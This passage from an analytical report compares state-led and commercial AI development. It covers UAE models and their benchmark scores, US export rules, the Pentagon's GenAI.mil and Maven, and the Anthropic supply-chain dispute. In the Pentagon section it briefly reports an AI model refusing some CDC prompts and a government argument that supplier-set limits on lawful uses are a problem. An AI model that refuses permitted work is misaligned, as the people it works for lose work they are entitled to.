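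G42, a company, is harder to classify. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, holds shares, and Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. The exact division of the shares is not public. G42 helped develop the Arabic model Jais, and in January 2026 it announced K2 Think V2 with the university and the American chip company Cerebras.

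### Falcon in 2023

TII released Falcon 40B in May 2023, and it soon led a widely watched ranking of open models on the website Hugging Face. Falcon 180B followed in September and overtook Meta's Llama 2. Comparisons at the time put Falcon 180B between GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4. ChatGPT was then ten months old and GPT-4 was six months old, so Falcon's lag was between six and ten months.

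Falcon could not match GPT-4, which led Epoch AI's index for about a year from March 2023, longer than any model since. But Falcon had few rivals among models that anyone could download. Meta's models were the main competition, Alibaba's first open models were a few weeks old, and DeepSeek had not released anything.

TII then turned to smaller models. The largest Falcon H1 has 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as Falcon 180B. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's TII challenges big tech dominance with open source Falcon AI models*, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, describes this as choosing better design over size. The article also says that Falcon has ranked consistently among the top open models since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with independent tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), which found in April 2026 that all ten of the best open-weight models came from Chinese laboratories.

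### Scores in 2026

Artificial Analysis made its index harder during the year, so the scores in the table are comparable only within a row. Tom's Hardware reported the November scores for the United States and China, which appear to use the same version of the index as the score of 31 for K2 Horizon, the university's newest model.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Emirati models |
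|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | K2 Think V2, 24; Falcon-H1R 7B, 16 |
| July to September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, above 57 | Kimi K3, 57 | K2 Horizon, 47 |
| November 2026 | 65 | 47 | K2 Horizon, 31 |

The January scores for the American and Chinese models come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, and those for the Emirati models come from LLMBase's *mbzuai Models* and Bazir. Artificial Analysis (2026) published Kimi K3's summer score, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) relayed K2 Horizon's.

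Falcon-H1R shows how much results on a developer's chosen test can differ from results on a broad one. TII advertised a score of 88.1% on a 2024 mathematics competition for American schools. Artificial Analysis had just dropped the 2025 edition from its index because the best models were scoring about 97%. On the index, Falcon-H1R scored higher than a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model but lower than an Alibaba model of about its own size.

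K2 Think V2 was also small, with 70 billion parameters. Financial Times' *UAE launches 'sovereign' open AI model to counter Chinese rivals* reported that its makers ranked it alongside the best open models from the United States and China, but it scored 18 points below GLM-4.7. The university had paid Artificial Analysis to test the model before its launch, though the fee does not seem to have inflated the score. Artificial Analysis found it about level with "equivalent" open models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba, which probably means models of similar size.

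The university had reason to want an outside test, because researchers at ETH Zurich had accused it of exaggerating the abilities of the first K2 Think. It had built that model on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, much as Yandex built its models, but trained its own base model for the second version. Jasper Dekoninck, one of the Zurich researchers, said the university had also checked its training data for benchmark questions, which addressed some of the earlier objections.

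### K2 Horizon

On 3 September 2026 the university released K2 Horizon, a family of six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. The largest was much better than the university's earlier models, scoring 32% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, compared with 9.5% for K2 Think V2. *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, IFM's own model description, reports that the 375-billion-parameter model also beat or equalled Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Ultra on every test both took. K2 Horizon is probably among the best open-weight models from outside China.

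K2 Horizon still trailed Chinese models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released eleven weeks earlier, did better on 14 of the 17 tests for which the institute lists both models. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 about six months behind American models when it came out, so K2 Horizon's lag was probably at least eight or nine months. Willison (2026) noted in mid-August that Qwen 3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with 27 billion parameters, had scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index. K2 Horizon later scored 47. The two models need a similar amount of computation per word, because K2 Horizon uses only 23 billion of its parameters at a time. But K2 Horizon has to store all 375 billion, and its makers recommend a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips.

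Another test asks models to produce documents and spreadsheets like those of office professionals. A judge picks the better of two models' results, and these choices determine the ratings. K2 Horizon's rating was 1,441 and Claude Fable 5's was 1,760. If the two ratings are on the same scale, the judge should prefer K2 Horizon's work to Claude Fable 5's about one time in seven.

An eight- or nine-month lag is similar to Falcon 180B's in 2023, so the UAE may be about as far behind the American frontier as it was then. Its position looks worse because Chinese companies now give away several better models.

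The university competes on openness instead. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes the release of the models' training data, code, logs and intermediate versions, which hardly any developer of a strong model publishes. A private company that did this would help its competitors copy its work, but a state-funded university can accept that, and other researchers can use the material to study how models learn. Dekoninck was less impressed by the university's claim to have the best fully open model, since so few models are fully open.

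Openness also lets outsiders check how far the models are home-grown. The K2 Horizon data include about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, so some of the models' skill may come from whichever models generated it.

### Money for models

K2 Think V2 needed fewer than 2,000 Nvidia H200 chips. TII had trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 of Nvidia's older A100s, which are roughly a third as fast. The K2 cluster was therefore at most about one and a half times as fast as the Falcon cluster. In the more than two years between them, the leading American developers had made their own clusters many times faster.

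That limits what we can learn from the UAE about state leadership. Abu Dhabi could have paid for a far larger training run but evidently preferred to spend the money elsewhere. Its models are good evidence of what a state laboratory can do with a modest budget and first-rate chips, but a wealthy government that put most of its AI money into one laboratory might do better.

### Why an index of sovereign AI puts Falcon first

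In July 2026 the market research firm Counterpoint Research ranked Falcon H1 first in the world on its Sovereign AI LLM Index. Sovereign AI is AI that a country builds or controls itself so as not to depend on foreign suppliers. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* lists the four things that Counterpoint assessed:

- whether the government leads the ownership of the model
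- whether the developers trained it from scratch or adapted an existing one
- how well it covers the local language and its dialects
- how widely people use it

Falcon H1 led on all four, but none of them measures whether a model can write difficult software or solve a physics problem. A country whose best model came from a private company would presumably lose points for ownership, however good the model was. Counterpoint Research's *Sovereign AI LLM Research Report* (2026) includes the United States and China only as reference benchmarks, so Falcon did not have to beat their models.

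Falcon does have strengths in government services and Arabic. Abu Dhabi has built Falcon H1 into TAMM, its app for government services, and an Arabic version led a ranking of Arabic models. TII said the Arabic model, launched in January 2026, beat Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 models more than twice its size, but those models were already 13 and 16 months old. For a resident renewing a permit in Gulf Arabic, good dialect coverage may well matter more than a high score in physics.

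The index is also a reasonable attempt to measure how vulnerable a country is to a foreign supplier cutting it off. Counterpoint cited a recent restriction on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a sign that this risk is growing. By its count, 56% of sovereign models are adaptations of existing open models. These adaptations lose points, though the original developer cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. Eric Xing, the university's president, told the Financial Times that even open weights are a risk for a country that does not know how the developer produced them.

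The index does not account for hardware dependence. Nvidia has a 92% share in it, presumably of the chips behind the models, according to the headline of *NVIDIA Dominates With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026). MBZUAI called K2 Think V2 "fully sovereign", but the model depended on American cloud services and Nvidia chips.

### From building models to hosting them

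Falcon struggled to win users from Meta and DeepSeek. G42 now puts its data centre business first and invests in American developers such as OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's summary of a Bloomberg report. Some other Emirati companies adapt existing models for particular customers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI fund, has also invested in OpenAI and formed infrastructure partnerships with Microsoft, Silver Lake and BlackRock. Abu Dhabi plans a large cluster of data centres for the OpenAI-led Stargate project, and the joint American-Emirati campus there is due to reach five gigawatts.

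The university, by contrast, trained its biggest model yet, so the shift applies to G42 and the investment funds more than to the whole country. On the day K2 Horizon came out, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). An Emirati ministry selected for access would have had a better model than the university could supply, with almost no delay.

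Owning shares in OpenAI or housing its computers does not give the UAE possession of the company's models, though. OpenAI keeps the weights and can refuse to serve a customer, and the US government can block exports of the chips.

### What Washington allowed

In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE to a more favourable group of countries for export control. It kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips but exempted a list of approved buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, a lawyers' summary, sets out the terms.

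| Buyer in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence; state-owned companies, contractors and grant recipients excluded |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence for 270 days, then they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence |
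| Other companies | Licence, unless they apply for approval and get it |

The 270-day period ends on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. The terms favour hosting over building, because OpenAI's local subsidiary can import chips freely, while MBZUAI may still need a licence if American officials treat it as a grant recipient rather than a government agency.

The UAE offered several things in exchange for this access. Under a framework agreed in May 2025, it promised to match its chip purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure. It also promised to stop others from diverting the technology. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* adds that the department cited Emirati support for the American campaign against Iran. Critics in Congress objected, pointing to Chinese influence in the UAE. A country that could offer neither wartime support nor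 billions in investment would find it hard to gain access this way.

### Military use

The Emirati armed forces have worked on AI mainly with the Americans. In February 2023 the UAE Navy and Task Force 59, a US Navy unit for unmanned systems, ran five crewless boats off the Emirati coast for a week. The boats sent images to shore, where software identified and classified passing ships. The UAE has also worked with the American arms company Anduril to produce autonomous drones, according to Military Times (2026). The July export rule lifted some restrictions on American help with Emirati drones.

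On 28 July 2026, CENTCOM (2026), the US military command for the Middle East, announced Task Force Talon Synapse, its first joint AI unit with another country. About 20 Americans and Emiratis in Abu Dhabi are to use AI for intelligence, protecting critical infrastructure and monitoring regional security. The two sides had not yet signed a memorandum of understanding at that point, but the unit had launched by 21 August, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE-US military AI task force launches after years of joint technology testing* (2026).

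The unit has a small staff of 20, and CENTCOM has not named the systems they will use, so it is unknown whether Falcon or K2 has any part in the work. Three and a half years after the naval experiment, the unit is evidence of an intention to adopt AI, but not yet of a system in regular use. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military forms first bilateral AI task force with United Arab Emirates* (2026) cites a former senior defence official who said the unit might be mostly a signal. The official wanted to know what secrets the two sides could share and how they would protect their networks from Iranian cyberattacks.

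The danger extends beyond networks to the data centres that give the UAE access to foreign AI, which are within range of Iranian missiles. During the war, Iran has struck Emirati infrastructure and American data processing facilities in the country.

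## The Pentagon's own chatbots and its move to commercial models

The companies that build the best models are American, so the American armed forces, unlike the Emirati ones, don't need a foreign supplier. Yet most of the Pentagon's three million staff waited three years after ChatGPT's release for a chatbot they could use at work. In the meantime, military laboratories built their own chatbots, and since December 2025 the Pentagon has replaced most of them with commercial products.

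### Chatbots from military laboratories

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot named after the Pentagon's network for unclassified work, NIPRNet, in June 2024. Leaders wanted troops to have a secure tool so they wouldn't put sensitive data into public chatbots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that more than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it before it closed.

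A state-run laboratory developed NIPRGPT using models built elsewhere. The Air Force never named the models, though they reportedly included versions of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, a spokesperson called it a set of commercial tools that industry and the laboratory had integrated. The government's main contribution was probably to connect the models to a protected network and set rules for using them. Some AI companies complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on something they already sold. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks, citing cybersecurity and data governance.

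The Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping the Army's own chatbot, CamoGPT, in 2024. CamoGPT draws on Army doctrine and training materials and can handle some classified information. In 2025 the Army added a separate workspace, which offered more than 23 commercial models by January 2026. The Pentagon also ran GAMECHANGER, a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents.

GenAI.mil, a single portal for the whole department, opened on 9 December 2025 and displaced much of this. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December, months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work without an export tool, and they lost their chat histories. GAMECHANGER closed on 26 June 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) is adding GAMECHANGER's documents to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. The Army kept CamoGPT for research and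 for testing agents, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI*.

NIPRGPT reached users 18 months before GenAI.mil, so the laboratory shortened the wait for almost a quarter of the workforce. The laboratory never tried to build a frontier model, and its early success is not evidence of whether it could have built one.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

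GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini for Government and added ChatGPT and Elon Musk's Grok on 31 August 2026. Its launch announcement, CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), used the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million users in the first two months, and CDAO counted more than 1.6 million by late June. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million at the end of August. These figures appear to count everyone who has ever logged in. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) described 1.5 million people as daily users in June, which is very unlikely because only about 1.6 million had ever used the platform.

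*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cites a senior official for the newest figure, which is harder to dismiss. That would be two-thirds of the workforce, and more people in that week than had logged in during the first nine months. ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted several hundred thousand new users in September, or the department may have changed how it counts.

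These numbers don't show how useful the platform is, partly because staff were ordered to use it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in and make AI part of their daily work, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

### What users complain about

The launch went badly in some offices. A pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on people's screens, and a senior Army official told DefenseScoop that colleagues wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that the rollout came without training or technical guidance, although the launch announcement promised free training. It also quotes a defence official who called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

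Some later complaints were about ordinary office work. In the spring of 2026, DefenseScoop reported that some users could ask the platform to sort survey results but could not download a spreadsheet, so they copied out the text and built the table by hand. Developers who tried to connect their own software often got errors. In *A first look at GenAI.mil*, a critique by Marine Corps staff, Rugge called the platform a secure foundation but not yet a transformative tool.

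MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent, built alongside soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another tool that cut the time to write a report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures come from the officer who leads the team that built the tools, and he had an incentive to choose his best examples. But unlike ICOT's researchers in Tokyo, the team worked in a tent next to the people who needed the software.

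### Three years from ChatGPT to every desk

| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | November 2022 | 0 |
| Air Force opens NIPRGPT | June 2024 | 18 |
| Pentagon approves Claude for sensitive unclassified data | June 2025 | 30 |
| Pentagon signs a contract with Anthropic | July 2025 | 31 |
| GenAI.mil opens with Gemini | December 2025 | 36 |
| ChatGPT and Grok join GenAI.mil | August 2026 | 45 |

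The best public account of why the Pentagon took time to adopt commercial models comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a clearance for top-secret work. Claude also needed approval for Impact Level 5, the highest security level for unclassified data. Anthropic then received a two-year contract worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar contracts.

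Defence and intelligence agencies were already using Claude in 2024 through established contractors, chiefly the software company Palantir, which had the clearances and the connections to secret networks. A small AI company could therefore reach classified users sooner through a partner than by selling to the Pentagon directly.

Security and contracts explain only part of the delay. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil on 9 February, but it went live almost seven months later. Constantin reports that the Pentagon's technology chief blamed unclear rules for slow early use. According to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank cited in Fortune (2026), staff shortages, a risk-averse culture, and problems with procurement and funding have delayed AI across the federal workforce.

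Whether three years is the right figure depends on the starting date. It is debatable whether a military could "obtain" a public website that it could not trust with its data. Counting from the contracts of July 2025, GenAI.mil took only five months. That is within the three to six months that PLA requests typically allow a supplier, and GenAI.mil serves far more people than most of those projects. But I would also count the earlier 31 months, because they went largely to the Pentagon's own checks and paperwork.

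The platform has shortened the delay before Pentagon staff get each new model, but they still don't get the latest versions immediately. When ChatGPT went live on the platform, staff got GPT-5.4 Terra, while OpenAI's latest model was GPT-5.6 Terra, according to DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

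GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work, mostly paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. Putting models on secret networks requires separate approvals, and by June 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with seven companies to do so, Constantin reports. Maven is the more important system for targeting and intelligence.

### Maven, from drone video to the war on Iran

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. Software would pick out vehicles, people and buildings, and the analysts would check the results. The first version was in use in the Middle East by the end of that year, eight months after the order, which is quick for any military.

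Google supplied some of Maven's early software. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Other firms took over, and Palantir built what became the Maven Smart System, which brings satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and intelligence reports together on one map and helps officers move from a detected object to an approved strike. Probasco, one of the CSET researchers who studied the PLA's requests, reported in 2024 that an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2003 headquarters that used more than 2,000. This result came from exercises in which nobody jammed the sensors or hid from them.

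On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work at the same time and planners had presumably chosen many of the targets beforehand.

One strike hit a school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 120 children. AI's role is disputed. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

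Outdated intelligence and too much reliance on AI are compatible explanations. If an old record listed the building as a military site, software using that record would repeat the mistake, and an officer approving targets quickly would have less time to compare the record with a recent photograph. A headquarters with 2,000 people could make the same error, and often did, but had more people who might notice it. It is not public whether Maven proposed the school, ranked it or only displayed it.

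Claude's role is even less clear. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he did not know, since the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude.

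### The terms that Anthropic would not drop

The day before the war began, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which no human makes the decision to kill. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

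In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, a category Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

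After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The military went on using Claude during the phase-out, mainly through Maven, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*.

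### The Pentagon's case

The department argues that a commander has to know before a battle whether a tool will work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its rules. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government's lawyers pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

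Congress and the courts set limits on surveillance and the use of force, and a supplier that adds its own limits takes part of that decision away from people whom voters can remove. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier which keeps control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

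### Anthropic's case

Amodei told the department that Anthropic objected to using Claude in autonomous weapons because the model was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law protects Americans less than it seems to.

Anthropic also denied that it could sabotage anything. The court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static, that Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. The two restrictions existed only in a contract. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object to the operation its executive had asked about, and had repeatedly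 offered to help the department move to another supplier.

I think the real-time phone call is the Pentagon's best point, because an officer can't wait for a company to answer. But it justifies choosing another supplier, not forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic. The government's conduct is also inconsistent with its fears. It threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

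The Pentagon appears to accept similar limits from a competitor. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its defence contracts do not allow mass domestic surveillance or directing autonomous weapons. Yet OpenAI had described its GenAI.mil product as "supporting all lawful uses". The two statements are consistent only if the contracts define the forbidden uses narrowly, or as things the law already forbids. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and the contracts are not public, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's limits are weaker or the Pentagon treated the two companies differently.

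### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

| Date (2026) | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| March | Blocks the measures for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the designation, 2 to 1 |
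| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She called the measures "illegal and baseless" but accepted that the department was free to choose its suppliers.

The appeals judges in Washington did not dispute Lin's reading of the statute before her. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that her statute requires a hostile motive, while the majority in Washington held that the 2018 supply chain law before them does not. For the majority, it was enough that Claude might fail to do what the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label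 Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law also required malice.

The majority's test could probably apply to any of the Pentagon's AI suppliers if relations soured, because every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

On 18 November the government asked the full court to let the ruling stand (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by the start of December, so the Pentagon could still keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

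The rest of the government has moved the other way, so civilian staff may have access to a model that Air Force planners are not allowed to use. *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (Business Today, 2026) reports that on 27 October Anthropic announced an agreement to sell Claude to federal, state and local bodies at a 40% discount. Anthropic says about 500 government organisations use Claude.

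### What it costs to rely on private laboratories

The Pentagon was excluding the developer of Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on Epoch's capability index in November. The US military's delay in adopting that model has no end date, and it stems from a contract dispute rather than a technical difficulty. The PLA does not face this problem with DeepSeek's models, whose weights are open.

The military's dependence on its suppliers is more limited than the Pentagon's memo suggested, though. A deployed model does not change, so a supplier that leaves can't take back what it has already delivered. The military does lose the next version, which matters within months at the present pace of releases. It also loses whatever staff have built around the old model, as NIPRGPT's users found when their platform closed.

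Having several suppliers limits the damage if one refuses a use. An official told DefenseScoop that the department wants to avoid being locked in to one vendor, and GenAI.mil now has three. Google left Maven in 2018 but later supplied the first model on GenAI.mil, which suggests that refusals may not last. But if every supplier refused the same use, the government would have no comparable model of its own.

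### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a public alternative is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department's 17 national laboratories provide supercomputers, scientists and large federal research datasets. The order requires the department to train models on that data for scientific work and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses and run experiments in automated laboratories.

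The mission aims to build specialised models for fields such as fusion, materials and biology, rather than the general-purpose frontier model envisaged in some proposals for a single national AI project. This is a sensible division of work, because the government holds the scarce data, as Chinese police forces did with pictures of faces. Records of nuclear tests and decades of particle physics, for example, are not on the open web.

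The mission relies on companies for nearly everything else. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, AMD and Anthropic. Nvidia and AMD design the processors for the laboratories' new AI supercomputers, and the AI developers offer their general-purpose models to the scientists.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic soon affected these laboratories too. After the president's order in February, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons for the Energy Department, told its teams to pause work using Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

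## What the cases share and what else could explain the gap

States played different roles in the eight cases, and how far their developers trailed the frontier had little to do with how soon their militaries used the technology.

| Case | State's role | Lag at the frontier | Source of the military's technology | Speed of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computing | Owner and planner | 7 to 8 years for mainframes | Special-purpose computers from state factories | Largely unknown |
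| Japan's Fifth Generation | Planner and sole funder | Never measured; the machines were not for sale | None | No military use |
| China's state laboratories | Owner | About 2 years in 2022 | Some institutes hold PLA contracts | Unknown |
| Chinese facial recognition | Customer and supplier of data | None around 2020; in the leading group in 2026 | Police bought from private companies | 28,000 police and related contracts by 2019 |
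| PLA | Customer | Builds no known frontier model | Open-weight models, mostly private and Chinese | First request 2 months after DeepSeek's R1; delivery perhaps 7 to 10 months after |
| Russia | Majority owner of Sberbank; buyer of drones | About 15 months | Garage-built drones, foreign chips, public software | Up to 3 years for the V2U drone's computer |
| United Arab Emirates | Owner and funder | 6 to 10 months in 2023; at least 8 or 9 in 2026 | Mainly American partners | No system known to be in regular use |
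| Pentagon | Customer | None; its suppliers lead | American companies | 8 months for Project Maven; 3 years for a chatbot on every desk |

No state-run laboratory in the table built the most capable system of its day. The Chinese facial recognition companies did, but the state was their customer and did not manage them. Adoption did not follow the same order as capability. Russia, for example, has weak language models but uses recognition drones widely.

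These cases fit the view that state control slows development, but nearly all of the states were also short of something else, such as chips, investors or peace.

### Chips, sanctions and war

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in their dataset in March 2025 and China about 15%. That is a ratio of five to one in 16-bit arithmetic, and nearly eight to one if each chip is rated at the lowest precision it supports. A gap this large could cause China to lag under any system of government.

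The UAE is the best case for separating the effect of chip access from that of state control, because its laboratories had first-rate Nvidia chips and still trailed Chinese companies that could not freely buy them. But its training runs were small, so its record is weak evidence of what its laboratories could have done with a large number of good chips.

Export controls also cannot easily explain why China's state laboratories trail its private companies, since they apply to both. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China and 41 in North America. But the count does not measure the machines' size, and private companies such as DeepSeek, whose parent stocked up on Nvidia chips before the ban, may have had better hardware.

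Russia has sanctions, war and state control all at once, so its record can't separate the effects of state control from those of the other two. Japan is a better test. In the 1980s it was rich, at peace and free to buy Western technology, and its project still ended without a product that Japanese computer makers wanted. So a state programme can fail without sanctions or war. But the ministry is not necessarily to blame, since the private makers of Lisp machines failed in much the same way.

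### Market size and talent

Russia and the UAE have small home markets for AI, and middle-sized countries trail even where private companies develop the models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France and Canada. Epoch AI picks these models by hand, and the count measures volume more than quality. Still, it suggests that the UAE might have trailed just as far with a private developer.

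China is the one country where the effect of state control can be separated from that of market size, because it is large and has both state-owned and private developers. The state-owned China Telecom and China Mobile sell to the same public as the private firms Alibaba and DeepSeek, but neither state-owned firm has come near the top of the Chinese rankings.

China is also the best case for examining the role of talent. Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin both worked on Wu Dao for the state-backed academy BAAI, and the companies they helped to found, Zhipu and Moonshot AI, later built far stronger models. This is the closest thing in the table to a controlled comparison, because the city, the export controls and some of the people were the same. However, the timing differed, since the companies did their best work after ChatGPT had made the goal obvious.

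A shortage of talent may also be a result of state control, not a separate explanation for the gap, because good researchers can leave a state institute for better pay. Universities lose researchers in the same way. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Immigration explains less of the American lead than one might think. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and American companies are still ahead, although many of the people who arrived earlier have stayed.

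### Money and who owns the computers

Money is the hardest explanation to separate from state control, because no government today is known to spend nearly as much on one laboratory as a leading American company does. Companies also pulled ahead quickly in computing power. In Pilz and colleagues' dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers, companies' share of the computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but governments publish more about their machines than companies do, so the true shift was probably larger.

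The fastest company supercomputers improved 2.7-fold a year over this period and the fastest public ones 1.9-fold. Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's xAI, had cost about $7 billion by March 2025. El Capitan, the largest known public machine, cost about $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's speed.

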